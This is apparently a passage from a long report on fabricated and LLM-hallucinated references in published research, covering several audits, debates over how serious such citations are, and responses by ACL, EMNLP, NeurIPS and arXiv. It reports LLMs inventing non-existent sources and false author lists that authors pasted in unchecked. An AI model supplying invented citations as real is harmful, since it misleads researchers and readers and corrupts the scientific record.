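In May 2026 Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who also led the test of 26 models described earlier, published an audit of references with four colleagues as a letter in *The Lancet*. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers*, the audit covered 2,471,758 papers in the open-access part of PMC, dated from January 2023 to 18 February 2026. The papers had 125.6 million references, and the team checked the 97.1 million that had a PMID, a number that should lead to one record in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research.

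CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. Software retrieved the record for each PMID and compared it with the reference. Filters set aside differences in formatting, and the software searched four databases for the cited work in each remaining mismatch. It classed the reference as fabricated if none of the databases had the work, and as an ordinary error if the work existed but the PMID was wrong. It found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The team estimated the precision at 91%, so about 360 of these references are probably genuine.

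News reports gave two sets of figures for the increase, "4 to 57 per 10,000" and "1 in 277", which measure different things. According to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), the number of fake citations per 10,000 papers rose from 4 to 57. The "1 in 277" figure is the share of papers with at least one fake citation.

| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference | The same, per 10,000 papers | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
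|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 21.8 | 51.3 (end of year) |
| 1 January to 18 February 2026 | 1 in 277 | 36.1 | 56.9 |

The figures for early 2026 are consistent with each other if the affected papers averaged 1.6 fabricated references each. Over the whole period, 91% of affected papers had one or two.

These rates are probably far too low. The *Lancet* audit left out the 23% of references that had no PMID, and an invented work is less likely to have one than a real article is. A fabricated reference could be counted only if it carried the PMID of some other work. Zhao and colleagues did not require references to have an identifier, and their rate for the same archive was about 20 times as high (0.27% of references, compared with about 0.013% at the end of 2025). The *Lancet* audit also measured its software's precision but not its recall, as noted in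 Practical Neurology, so there is no estimate of how many fabricated references the software missed.

The *Lancet* audit could not determine what caused the increase. Besides careless use of LLMs, CIDRAP lists several possible causes, including deliberate misconduct, changes in which journals PMC indexes, and paper mills, which are businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts. In one surgical journal, the same two people were authors on 11 papers from 2025 that covered subjects as different as gene editing and gut bacteria and contained 15 fabricated references in total. Topaz and colleagues regard this as consistent with a paper mill. Paper mills can also use LLMs, so paper mills and LLM use may overlap as explanations.

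One publisher had a rate of fabricated references more than 14 times that of the most selective journals, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Topaz would not name the publisher and told Retraction Watch that comparing publishers would be misleading without adjusting for the number and type of papers each has in PubMed. Review articles, for example, were 57% more likely than other papers to have a fabricated reference.

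### Conferences on language processing

Sakai and colleagues examined all 17,842 papers from three language-processing conferences and their workshops in 2024 and 2025. They searched four databases for the cited titles and checked the unmatched ones by hand. They confirmed at least one hallucinated citation in 295 papers.

| Conference | Papers | With a hallucinated citation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
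| NAACL, June 2024 | 1,561 | 2 | 0.1% |
| ACL, August 2024 | 2,721 | 7 | 0.3% |
| EMNLP, November 2024 | 2,954 | 11 | 0.4% |
| NAACL, April 2025 | 1,929 | 35 | 1.8% |
| ACL, July 2025 | 4,510 | 86 | 1.9% |
| EMNLP, November 2025 | 4,167 | 154 | 3.7% |

The audit does not include any years before ChatGPT, but the low rate in 2024 gives an upper limit for human error. That year's total includes human errors, so under these rules they can account for at most about 0.3% of papers. They cannot explain a rate of 3.7% a year later unless authors suddenly became much more careless.

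At EMNLP 2025, 3.3% of main conference papers had a hallucinated citation, so weaker reviewing at workshops does not explain the increase either.

The true rates are probably higher, because Sakai and colleagues checked only references that mentioned arXiv or one of the field's own venues. They would have missed an invented article attributed to a psychology journal, for example. They also stopped checking a paper once they had confirmed one hallucinated citation, so their results don't show what share of all references were hallucinated.

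They warn against assuming that the authors of these papers used an LLM, since some may have copied a false entry from a database.

### Computing education

Denny and colleagues examined 113,588 references from 5,225 computing education publications dated from 2021 to early 2026. Software could not match 239 of the references to any record. The team found another 225 with errors in the authors' names by comparing references with the ACM's records by hand. They searched online for all 464 and classed 30 as hallucinated. Those 30 appeared in 14 papers, all from 2025 or 2026.

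Thirteen of the 30 references matched no recognisable real paper. The other 17 gave the title of a real paper but named at least some false authors. An audit that checked only titles would have missed most of these 17.

The field's largest conference, the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, had three hallucinated references in 2025 and 17 in 2026. Counting references exaggerates the increase, because several of those in 2026 came from the same papers. The number of affected papers rose from three to seven, which was 2.3% of the papers in 2026. If both years had the same number of papers and the same underlying rate, chance alone would produce a rise at least this large about one time in six, so the change at SIGCSE is weak evidence of an increase on its own.

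The absence of any cases from 2021 to 2024 is more informative, but the search was narrow in every year. About 74,000 of the references did not match a record in the ACM's library, and the team followed up only the 904 that seemed to cite a computing education venue. The search would therefore have missed an invented article in another field's journal.

### Other audits of NeurIPS

Two other research teams have audited NeurIPS papers, and both found higher rates than GPTZero did.

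In the audit described earlier, Xu and colleagues confirmed 739 invalid references in 604 of 56,381 papers from eight conferences, including NeurIPS and ICML. They could not trace 603 of the references to any work, and the other 136 cited real works but got details badly wrong. The share of papers with an invalid reference stayed between 0.76% and 0.98% from 2020 to 2024, then rose to 1.61% in 2025.

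For NeurIPS, Xu and colleagues give only a six-year average of 1.51%. If the NeurIPS rate rose in line with the other conferences in 2025, it would have been about 2.3%, roughly twice GPTZero's figure. But some of these errors were not caused by LLMs. Sixteen papers cite AugMix, a real method for making image classifiers more robust, under the same wrong title. Xu and colleagues traced the title to the "cite" button on OpenReview, the website that many machine learning conferences use for peer review.

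Russinovich and colleagues reported a much higher rate in July 2026. They checked the camera-ready versions of papers from NeurIPS, ICLR, ICML and USENIX Security with their own software, which searches several databases and then the web. Roughly one in twenty NeurIPS 2025 papers had at least two likely hallucinated references, compared with 29 papers, or 0.6% of those scanned, in GPTZero's table. The researchers also found likely hallucinated citations in award-winning papers.

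The gaps in GPTZero's table could account for part of the difference. A result like "one in twenty" is also very sensitive to false alarms. If software wrongly flagged just 0.7% of genuine references at random, about 5% of papers with 50 references would have two or more flags even if none of their citations were hallucinated. The increase since ChatGPT that Russinovich and colleagues observed at several conferences is harder to explain this way, because false alarms should affect earlier papers too.

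*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) shows how large such errors can be. Its first version, an audit of survey papers on AI, reported that about 17% of references could not be resolved. For the second version, the researchers read the reference lists from the papers' source files and checked the doubtful entries by hand. They found 13 false references among 9,012, or 0.14%. Nine of the 13 mixed details from different real works.

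### How do the results compare?

The next table gives the results as percentages. The rate per reference for NeurIPS again assumes 50 references per paper, and the rate for the *Lancet* audit uses its average of 39 checked references per paper. The table also includes Bienz and colleagues' audit of high-performance computing conferences, described earlier, for comparison.

| Audit | Papers covered | Papers affected | References affected |
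|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | NeurIPS 2025 | At least 1.05% | At least 0.04% |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS 2025 | About 5% with two or more | Usually below 1% |
| Xu and colleagues | Eight AI and security conferences, 2025 | 1.6% | 0.03% (2020–25) |
| Sakai and colleagues | Three language-processing conferences, 2025 | 2.6% | – |
| Bienz and colleagues | Four high-performance computing conferences, 2025 | 3.7% | – |
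| Denny and colleagues | SIGCSE Technical Symposium 2026 | 2.3% | – |
| The *Lancet* audit | Biomedical papers, early 2026 | 0.36% | 0.014% |
| Zhao and colleagues | PMC, August 2025 | – | 0.27% |
| Zhao and colleagues | arXiv, August 2025 | – | 0.39% |

The share of papers affected is much higher than the share of references that are false, because each paper has dozens of references and a single false one makes it an affected paper. If 0.1% of references were false and scattered at random, about 2% of papers with 20 references would be affected, and about 5% of papers with 50. If the false references always came in pairs, the share of papers affected would be roughly half as large.

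Differences in method probably explain much of the variation in the table. Xu and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues judged references mainly by their titles, while GPTZero, Denny and colleagues, and Russinovich and colleagues also counted references with real titles but false authors. The *Lancet* audit checked only references with a PMID, and Sakai and colleagues checked only some of the references. Zhao and colleagues subtracted a baseline to remove ordinary errors from the total, while others relied on people to exclude them one by one.

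The papers also differ, in that most arXiv preprints have not been through the selection that NeurIPS papers have, and the early 2026 papers come from a time when the rate was higher. Ranking fields or conferences from this table would therefore mean little. The two PMC results cover the same archive and nearly the same period but differ by a factor of 20, which shows how much a change of method alone can alter the result.

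Even so, five of the six computing results are above GPTZero's 1% for NeurIPS, and most of them come from audits that were also likely to undercount. So the 1% figure is unlikely to be too high, and NeurIPS does not seem unusually careless.

### When did the increase begin, and what caused it?

Comparisons over time within an audit are more reliable than comparisons between audits, because each team used the same method throughout. The rise was steepest from mid-2024 onwards in both Zhao and colleagues' results and the *Lancet* audit. The conference rates rose in 2025. Conferences publish papers several months after submission, so a change in habits in the second half of 2024 would show up mostly in 2025 papers.

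ChatGPT had been available for about 18 months by mid-2024, and signs of LLM use in scientific writing were already widespread in 2023. The delay has several explanations.

Topaz and colleagues point to publication times. According to CIDRAP, they estimate that biomedical papers take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so papers written with LLM help would have reached PMC from mid-2024. But this accounts for only part of the 18 months, and it cannot explain why the increase on arXiv began at about the same time, since papers can appear on arXiv without peer review.

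Zhao and colleagues suggest that people at first used LLMs mostly to polish their prose, and later also used AI search and research assistants to find references. This seems plausible, though such tools invent fewer references than LLMs without search. False references could still increase if far more authors used LLMs to find sources, or if many used them without search.

Xu and colleagues instead attribute the jump in 2025 to AI agents that write whole sections of papers with little supervision, but their data give this little support. Around nine in ten of the affected papers had only one invalid reference, and a paper with an automatically written reference list would probably have more. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern on arXiv. The share of papers in which up to a tenth of references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no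 match rose by only 0.1 points.

We don't need to know how authors used LLMs to argue that LLMs are the main cause. On arXiv, subfields with more signs of LLM use also tend to have more hallucinated citations, as was mentioned earlier for individual papers. The correlation between subfields is 0.44, so differences in LLM use account for only about a fifth of the variation, and the correlation could partly reflect something else, such as an influx of new authors. But Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they measured LLM use with a different method.

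The other explanations each account for only part of the evidence. A change in the journals that PMC indexes would not affect computing conferences. Growth in the number of papers would raise the number of false references but not the rate. Copying from databases spreads false references, and Zhao and colleagues found that Google Scholar listed a growing number of works that existed only as citations in other papers. But someone or something had to produce those entries before they could be copied, and copying was common long before 2024.

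It is less clear whether the rate is still rising. In the *Lancet* audit, it rose from 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025 to 56.9 in early 2026. This was a smaller rise than before, but the 2026 figure covers only seven weeks. None of these series extends beyond February 2026, so they predate most of the year's new models and the stricter checks some conferences have introduced.

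## Does a hallucinated citation discredit the paper?

A hallucinated citation usually shows that the authors did not check their references, but rarely that their results are wrong. NeurIPS had a rule that allowed it to withdraw papers for this kind of carelessness, but there seems to be no public record of it doing so for any of the 51 papers in GPTZero's table.

### What was the rule?

NeurIPS let authors use any tool to write their 2025 papers, and they did not have to declare an LLM used only for writing, editing or formatting. But the conference's LLM policy made them responsible for the whole paper, including the references, and an FAQ below the policy ruled out "citations of non-existent material".

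NeurIPS also reserved the right to investigate a paper at any time, even after the conference, and to revoke its publication status if it found a violation. The policy's example of a violation is using LLM-generated references without verifying that they exist, are correct and suit the context.

GPTZero made this rule sound stricter than it is. Shmatko and colleagues write that NeurIPS considers hallucinated citations "grounds for a paper's rejection or revocation, similar to ICLR". NeurIPS could revoke a paper for this reason, but its policy does not mention rejection and allows it to do nothing even after an investigation finds a violation. ICLR went much further, calling hallucinated references a violation of its code of ethics and saying it would desk-reject any paper that contained them.

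Goldman writes that, under long-standing academic norms, even one fabricated citation would in principle be grounds for rejection. Goldman cites no source for this norm, and editors have traditionally asked for corrections to ordinary citation errors.

### How did the NeurIPS board respond?

The board told Goldman that it was monitoring the use of LLMs in papers and that "significantly more effort is required to determine the implications" of GPTZero's findings. It added that even if LLMs had caused incorrect references in 1.1% of papers, the content of those papers was "not necessarily invalidated". For example, an author might give an LLM a partial description of a source and ask it to format the reference.

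A false reference does not make a correct theorem wrong, but few critics have claimed that it does. The board did not say whether the authors had broken its rule, though its own example suggests that they had. The example may excuse an author's motives, but it describes pasting in an LLM's reference without checking it, which the policy gives as an example of a violation.

In a very similar case in July 2026, *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, retracted a commentary on immune tissue around the ageing brain. 李 and 梅 (2026) report in *谁的锅？* ("Whose fault is it?"), a Chinese news report, that the two authors gave Microsoft's Copilot the PubMed numbers of their sources and asked it to turn them into formatted references. They did not check the output, and most of the dozen or so references could not be traced.

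These authors had apparently started with real sources, and *PNAS* retracted the commentary anyway. But the journal also retracted it because the authors had used AI to make a figure, which it forbids. A commentary also has no data of its own, so its argument depends more on its references than an experimental paper's does.

### The case for treating it as serious

Jessica replied directly to the board in a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. She argues that conferences should treat invented references like invented experimental results, because authors cite earlier work to support their claims and a reference to work that doesn't exist is false evidence. On this view, it makes no difference how many false references there are, whether they got in by accident, or whether the main conclusions are probably right.

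The post also argues that authors who let an LLM handle their references and leave no time to check them either do not understand what mistakes LLMs make or do not make accuracy a priority. Machine learning researchers should know about these mistakes, which leaves the second explanation. If a conference says that hallucinated references may not matter, it tempts authors to keep taking the risk.

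Ansari argues against what he calls the "harmless error" defence, which treats a bad citation as a minor formatting problem. A reader who sees "Smtih" for "Smith" can still find the source, but nobody can find a paper that does not exist. An invented reference serves none of the purposes of a citation. It can also credit the wrong people, as the control theory paper did with the nine power engineers. Ansari adds that sound mathematics in the paper does not help later researchers who waste time looking for the source or copy the reference into their own work.

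Edward Tian of GPTZero told Goldman that citations matter especially in AI because its results are "notoriously hard to reproduce". Other researchers use citations to trace a result back to something they can test, which they can't do when the citation is hallucinated.

### How good are these arguments?

The comparison with invented results is too strong for most cases. Readers can still judge a paper's experiments and proofs after a false reference is removed, but removing invented results may leave them nothing to judge.

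Jessica also defines a hallucinated reference more narrowly than GPTZero does. She counts a reference as hallucinated only if an average reader could not work out, in a reasonable time, which paper the authors meant. The *SimWorld* entry for WebVoyager would not qualify, because its title is correct. The post's severe conclusion therefore does not apply to everything in GPTZero's table.

Some commenters thought the post gave too few explanations for the authors' behaviour. One suggested that many researchers regard citations as a formality. In health research, for example, authors routinely cite a study of how common a disease is to say that the disease is bad. This commenter wanted to judge a false reference by the kind of statement it supports. Another recalled publishing an influential paper with a major error in its second sentence, which a copy editor had introduced and the authors had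 not noticed. A third replied that editors rarely alter references, and suspected that most of the NeurIPS authors had asked an LLM to write text and supply the citations.

Ansari goes too far in calling an invented reference "fundamentally fraudulent, whether or not the fraud was intentional". Fraud normally requires an intention to deceive, and Ansari acknowledges elsewhere in the study that the evidence cannot separate fraud from negligence or honest mistakes.

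Tian's point about reproducibility applies to only some citations. To repeat an experiment, other researchers mostly need the paper's own code, data and description of the method. They need the cited work when the authors borrowed a method or dataset and cited its source instead of describing it.

Sakai and colleagues make the fullest case for leniency. After auditing language-processing conferences, they argued that conferences should not punish authors after publication. They think a few false references call for a correction, and that authors need tools to catch such errors before submission. They also argue that reviewers accepted these papers for their substantive contributions. But Sakai and colleagues did not assess the papers' quality, and the reviewers presumably assumed the references were real. ACL, one of the conferences in the audit, later took the opposite course and threw out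 over 100 accepted papers, and arXiv holds that such errors destroy trust in a whole paper.

These replies do not refute the argument about incentives, because it does not depend on whether any result is wrong. If authors face consequences only when a false reference undermines their findings, most have little reason to check their references. This supports enforcing a clear rule in future, but not necessarily retracting old papers. Jessica, too, thought it mattered little whether NeurIPS let the 2025 authors correct their papers or made them retract, as long as it showed that it would not tolerate such references from then on.

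### What difference does the kind of error make?

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether the result is false, whether the authors were negligent, and whether the citation harms the scientific record. The answers differ from case to case.

| False reference | Is the result in doubt? | Were the authors negligent? | Is the record damaged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real paper with false authors | No | Yes, perhaps mildly | Yes, the wrong people get credit |
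| Invented source for a background remark | No | Yes | Yes, but a correction is easy |
| Invented source for a claim the result needs | Yes, until someone supplies a real source or a proof | Yes, seriously | Yes |
| 13 inventions in one paper | Not directly, but its account of earlier work is | Yes, very seriously | Yes |

*TokenSwap*, a paper on stopping LLMs from repeating memorised text, contains a hallucinated citation of the mildest kind. It cites "Fast inference from transformers via speculative decoding", a real paper on making LLMs write faster, with the right title, conference and year. In the author list, however, only the first author's surname is correct. Readers can still find the paper by its title, so the error doesn't affect *TokenSwap*'s argument, but it credits two people who had no part in the work instead of the other authors.

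The best examples of hallucinated citations that seem to support only a background remark are in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, a paper on misleading patterns that LLMs pick up from sentence structure. It cites an article on LLMs in legal document analysis and another on LLMs in financial forecasting. Shmatko and colleagues found that neither the articles nor the two journals exist. Judging by the titles, the authors wanted to say that people use LLMs in law and finance, which is true and which many real papers would support. The authors could delete both references without changing any results, but they cannot have read either article.

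A false reference is far more serious when a result depends on it. If a proof uses a theorem from a paper that does not exist, the theorem may still be true, but the proof has a gap until someone proves the theorem or finds a proof elsewhere. If a results table compares a new method with an older one whose source nobody can find, readers may reasonably ask whether anyone ran the older method.

The closest example in GPTZero's table may be in *NUTS*, which reconstructs nutrient levels at the ocean surface with a two-scale model. It cites "Poisson equation for multiscale diffusions" by Étienne Pardoux and Alexander Veretennikov. The two have often published together on the Poisson equation, but not under this title. A two-scale model could well rely on their work, so the theory *NUTS* needed probably exists. A reader checking the model's assumptions would still have to guess which of Pardoux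 and Veretennikov's papers to read.

The paper with 13 entries proposes a way to measure a language model's uncertainty by making it give varied answers. Its false references include four on generating or cleaning up text by removing noise, two on recognising paraphrases and three on estimating uncertainty or confidence. Another, "Semantically diverse language generation", has a title very close to the paper's subject and somewhat resembles a real article.

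None of this makes the paper's measurements wrong. But NeurIPS reviewers also score originality, which authors show by explaining how their method differs from earlier ones. With so many sources missing, readers cannot rely on that explanation and would have to survey the earlier work themselves.

Nobody has counted how many of the 100 entries belong to each kind. GPTZero's table gives the references but not the sentences that cite them, and Ansari classified the entries by what was wrong with them, not what they supported. One commenter on Jessica's post thought most of the affected papers did not cite the missing works for a theorem or an earlier result, but gave no figures. Someone could test this by reading the 51 papers.

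### Were the authors negligent?

Nearly all of them probably were, by the standard in the NeurIPS policy. NeurIPS asks authors to check that an LLM's references are correct, and a title search takes about a minute. The standard applies even if the LLM was only supposed to fix the formatting, as in Jessica's story about the friend who submitted the LLM's version without rereading it.

Authors who copied a false reference from a database have a better excuse. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for "Distraction-based attack prompts", a nonexistent ACL 2024 paper that at least two real papers cite. An author who searched for the title would have found the entry and might have taken it as proof that the paper existed. But anyone who tried to open the paper would have discovered the mistake, so Sakai and colleagues conclude that such authors had not consulted the original source.

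Negligence also varies in degree. A tired author can miss one garbled entry in a list of 50. Thirteen false entries, three of them with arXiv numbers ending in "XXXX", suggest that nobody read the list. Responsibility within a team is harder to assign, since one person usually compiles the references and the others trust that person. NeurIPS avoided the problem by making all authors responsible.

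### What harm does it do to the record?

False credit is the most direct harm. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) reports that on 31 March the editor in chief of *Disability Studies Quarterly* emailed Sarah Richardson, a professor, about a hallucinated citation involving her work. The editor wanted the scholars concerned to know that someone had cited them falsely. Richardson had seen such citations in her students' work but was surprised to find herself in one.

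Even small errors can do harm, because other authors copy them. Sakai and colleagues describe another case, in which Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar both had faulty records for a real 2019 report on safe exploration in reinforcement learning. Semantic Scholar's record left out the first author, Alex Ray, and Google Scholar's had an incorrect arXiv number that has spread to hundreds of later citations. The errors have lasted for years even though the report is easy to find.

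Zhao and colleagues also worry that new LLMs will learn false references from published papers. Topaz and colleagues found little sign of this, so the concern that people and software will copy the references is better supported.

A single false reference does little damage, and a correction repairs most of it. The correction does not fix copies of the reference that already appear in other papers, which is a reason to correct it soon even if the paper's results are sound.

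### Do false references go with other defects?

A false reference is a warning about the whole paper if authors who neglect their references also neglect their experiments. There is some evidence that they do, but none of it comes from checking the results of the NeurIPS papers.

The largest comparison is by Zhao and colleagues, who obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025 an estimated 2.2% of the references in these manuscripts were hallucinated, 4.5 times the rate in those arXiv accepted. Moderators do not systematically check reference lists, so they presumably rejected most of these manuscripts for other faults. But if the moderators or their automated screening tools tend to pick out writing that looks machine-made, the difference may reflect LLM use more than bad science.

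Sakai and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern. In the review rounds for ACL and EMNLP 2025, their software flagged unmatched references in 30% and 24% of the submissions that authors had made public, compared with 18% and 19% of accepted papers. Reviewers may have rejected more of the flagged papers because those papers were worse. However, most flags were false alarms, fewer than a fifth of submissions were public, and some authors may have fixed their references before the final version.

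False references appear alongside other errors in the same reference list. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* audited 50 survey papers and confirmed 13 false references, 11 of them in two papers. One of those two also had more errors in details such as authors and dates than any other paper in the audit, and the other had the most references that only partly matched a real work.

Retractions offer a few cases. Besides the *PNAS* commentary with its forbidden figure, 李 and 梅 describe an article that the *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted in May 2026. Its only author, an American high school student, had used AI to find and understand sources and had not checked them. The journal also found evidence that someone had manipulated the peer review. The other example from 李 and 梅, a paper on forty years of falling fertility in Hong Kong, was retracted over AI-invented references, and they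 mention no second fault. Journals examine a paper closely before retracting it, so a second fault is more likely to be noticed in a retracted paper than in others.

Some of the papers that Russinovich and colleagues flagged had won awards. An award does not guarantee that a paper is correct, but these cases make it harder to argue that only bad papers have false references.

Suppose 10% of accepted papers have an error serious enough to undermine the main result, and that these papers are 4.5 times as likely as the others to contain a false reference. Finding a false reference would then raise the odds of a serious error from 1:9 to 1:2, or the probability from 10% to 33%. Readers would have good reason to look more closely at such a paper, but two out of three would still be sound. Both inputs are guesses, and the 4.5 comes from manuscripts rejected by arXiv, which differ greatly from papers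 accepted at NeurIPS.

A better test would compare the 51 papers with similar NeurIPS papers without hallucinated citations. Bianchi and colleagues have built software that looks for mathematical and other mistakes, and experts could check its findings without knowing which group a paper came from. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

### What happened to the 51 papers?

As of December 2026, there appears to be no announcement or news report of NeurIPS revoking, correcting or formally investigating any of the papers. The board did not promise an investigation in its statement to Fortune, even though its policy allowed one at any time.

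The only correction on GPTZero's page is the one from *AutoSciDACT*, and a note on a company's website does not change the published paper.

Some authors may have fixed their references without telling anyone. A later arXiv version of *NFL-BA* and the arXiv version of *SimWorld* each lack an error that GPTZero listed. But arXiv is separate from the NeurIPS proceedings, and authors can replace their arXiv papers whenever they like. Comparing the 51 reference lists in the proceedings with GPTZero's table would show what has changed there.

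## What have conferences and arXiv done since?

Several conferences now reject papers that cite nonexistent works, and arXiv bans the authors for a year. NeurIPS stated its rule more firmly for 2026 but does not seem to have announced any check of references in its main track.

### ACL rejected papers it had already accepted

ACL 2026's program chairs used software to look for false references only after accepting papers. According to ACL, they checked the camera-ready versions and found over 100 papers that cited nonexistent works. Program chairs and senior area chairs reviewed every flagged reference by hand, and the conference then desk-rejected the papers. The program chairs acknowledged that some authors might already have made travel plans.

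By then the papers were no longer anonymous and were about to be published, which is apparently why the chairs had not used the software earlier. Reviewers had already found many nonexistent references on their own, and those submissions were also desk-rejected. ACL has not said how many of the 100 or more accepted papers already contained false references when reviewers read them.

The chairs treat a nonexistent reference as a breach of ACL's publication ethics policy, and did not try to find out whether an LLM was responsible. Ignoring the source makes the rule much easier to apply, but an author who copied a false entry from a database gets the same penalty as one who had an LLM invent it.

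ACL's executive later decided that affected papers "must go through the normal resubmission process". Authors have to resubmit, as after any other rejection, even if they only need to fix the reference list. ACL's statement does not mention an appeal or an earlier offer of a quicker route, such as reinstating papers once their references were correct, though its wording suggests that someone had offered or proposed one.

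### EMNLP and EACL check every submission

In its call for papers, which LINGUIST List published as *2026 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (Hungary)*, EMNLP announced that it might desk-reject submissions with hallucinated citations. It might also bar all their authors from "committing" papers to EMNLP in 2026 and 2027. Authors commit a paper when they send it to a conference after getting reviews through ACL Rolling Review, a system that several language-processing conferences share.

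GPTZero announced that its software would check every reference in every EMNLP submission, and that area chairs or more senior organisers would verify the flags. The results came out on 28 August. EMNLP had desk-rejected 258 submissions by 1,166 authors, according to Paperpal's *258篇论文因参考文献问题被拒* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells a rival reference checker. Each of the rejected papers met at least one of two conditions:

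- at least one reference had a title that belongs to no real work;
- at least three references had seriously wrong author lists, with half or more of the names not matching the intended work.

These criteria are close to the two kinds of error that Bienz and colleagues did not find in any of the 2021 papers they checked, so they fit the evidence on the mistakes people make without LLMs. They are also more lenient than GPTZero's definition. The *SimWorld* citation that credits WebVoyager to John Doe and Jane Smith would not have been enough for rejection alone, because its title is correct.

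The penalties were lighter than the call for papers had allowed. Paperpal reports that the authors could not commit the rejected papers to EMNLP 2026. EMNLP 2026 will recommend a further restriction to the organisers of the 2027 conference only for the 35 authors (3% of the total) who had more than one paper rejected. EMNLP also referred the cases to ACL's publication ethics committee.

EACL, the European conference in the same field, has made a similar arrangement with GPTZero for 2027. It may desk-reject a paper with "any unverifiable reference" and exclude all its authors from two editions of the conference. This standard is more likely than EMNLP's to penalise genuine references, because academic databases lack many real sources. Fair results depend on how well the organisers review the flags.

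### arXiv's one-year ban

On 14 May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, the chair of arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors who do not check what an LLM has written for them. The ban requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as hallucinated references or remarks the LLM left in the text. 404 Media gives one of Dietterich's examples, a note telling the author to fill in a table "with the real numbers from your experiments". After the ban, authors can post a paper on arXiv only if a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted it.

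According to The Next Web, a moderator has to find the evidence and a section chair has to confirm it. Authors can appeal. CERN Courier (2026) adds that arXiv uses an algorithm to identify suspect papers and readers can file complaints about papers already online.

Dietterich gave no end date for the peer-review requirement, so it sounded permanent. But Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier in July that an author can request reinstatement after the suspension, and that arXiv will ask for peer-reviewed work "in a number of cases", depending on the reason for the suspension. The restriction typically ends after three such papers. No author banned since the announcement has reached the reinstatement stage yet, because the first of those bans will not expire until May 2027.

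The policy is also hard for authors to look up. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, notes that Dietterich set it out in a thread on X rather than on a formal page of arXiv's site. Sigurðsson calls the policy enforcement of existing rules. Dietterich told Nature that arXiv was already penalising authors but had no standard penalty for misusing AI until recently. It publicised the new penalty as a deterrent.

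All co-authors normally share the penalty, since arXiv holds everyone who agreed to be an author responsible for the whole paper. Sigurðsson described two exceptions. Someone whose name was added without consent is not responsible, and arXiv would generally notify the institution of whoever added it. For a collaboration of thousands, arXiv would let the collaboration identify and punish the member who posted the paper without clearance. A team of ten doesn't get this exception, although a student who ran one experiment may know as little about the reference list as a physicist in a huge collaboration.

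GPTZero claims some of the credit for the ban, writing in the headline of its own account that its research "motivates" the policy. But Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Times Higher Education that the ban "undoubtedly follows" from the audit by Zhao and colleagues. His explanation seems more likely, because the audit appeared only six days before the announcement and Paul Ginsparg, who founded arXiv, co-wrote it.

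### Can arXiv enforce the ban?

In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), Richardson doubts that arXiv's ban will work. He points out that staff must judge each case and answer each appeal, while thousands of affected papers arrive every year. If arXiv punishes only a few of them, the risk may be too small to deter anyone.

The audit by Zhao and colleagues suggests that "thousands" is an understatement. They estimated 3,353 hallucinated citations on arXiv in August 2025 alone. At two per paper, that would be about 1,700 papers. If staff could deal with 50 cases a month, each would have about a 3% chance of leading to a ban.

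Whether that is enough depends on who the offenders are. Brian Nosek of the Center for Open Science told Nature he had informal evidence that a small number of people produce much of the low-quality AI material. If so, a few hundred bans could remove a large share of it. Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin, who studies paper mills, welcomes the policy for a similar reason, telling Times Higher Education that it mainly targets paper mills and that legitimate authors can still appeal. But Zhao and colleagues found hallucinated citations spread thinly over many papers, so bans are better suited to stopping mass producers than to catching ordinary authors with one or two bad references.

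Natalie Khalil, who founded an AI peer-review company, objected that banned researchers will publish elsewhere. Dietterich replied in Nature that this is no reason to let them post on arXiv, and that platforms need to work together.

arXiv does not appear to have published the number of bans. The closest thing to a figure comes from 澎湃新闻 (2026), a Chinese news outlet summarising a report in Nature, which mentions that arXiv banned "a batch" of authors in May over hallucinated references. Nearly 300 volunteer moderators handle about 1,000 papers a day. Dietterich said in October that arXiv was testing moderation tools based on LLMs but was still far from using them. Part of the difficulty, Sigurðsson told CERN Courier, is that such tools quickly go out of date as AI improves and authors adapt.

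In October arXiv began limiting every author to two submissions per calendar month and three active submissions at a time, as Gault (2026) reports for 404 Media. This saves moderators' time without requiring them to prove misconduct, but it delays good papers by productive researchers. Victor Galitski, a physicist at the University of Maryland, warned that co-authors could get around the limit by taking turns to submit.

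### NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML

NeurIPS (2026) writes in its handbook for the 2026 main track that there have been many cases of hallucinated citations in literature reviews, and that these violate its Code of Conduct. The 2025 policy already prohibited citing nonexistent material, so the handbook mainly makes that rule more explicit.

The penalty is less clear. The handbook lists sanctions for violating the Code of Ethics, a separate document that complements the Code of Conduct. NeurIPS may revoke a paper's publication status, remove people from the reviewing system, share their identities with other conferences, inform their institutions or restrict future submissions. The handbook does not specify which of these, if any, would apply to one false reference.

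There also seems to be no announcement that NeurIPS screened main-track references in 2026, and no count of papers rejected because of their references. However, according to the guidelines for the Evaluations and Datasets track (NeurIPS, 2026), the organisers ran automated checks on the files describing each dataset and desk-rejected submissions that clearly failed. Reviewers also received an automated report on each dataset, with instructions to apply their own judgement. A report on each paper's reference list could work in much the same way.

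In 2026, ICLR rejected papers over false references, but it is unknown how many of its 779 desk rejections were for this reason. ICLR has also hired GPTZero to check future submissions.

ICML's best-documented step in 2026, an experiment on reviewers' use of LLMs, did not concern authors' references. There seems to be no published count of ICML papers rejected over false references.

### The track that screened for AI-written text

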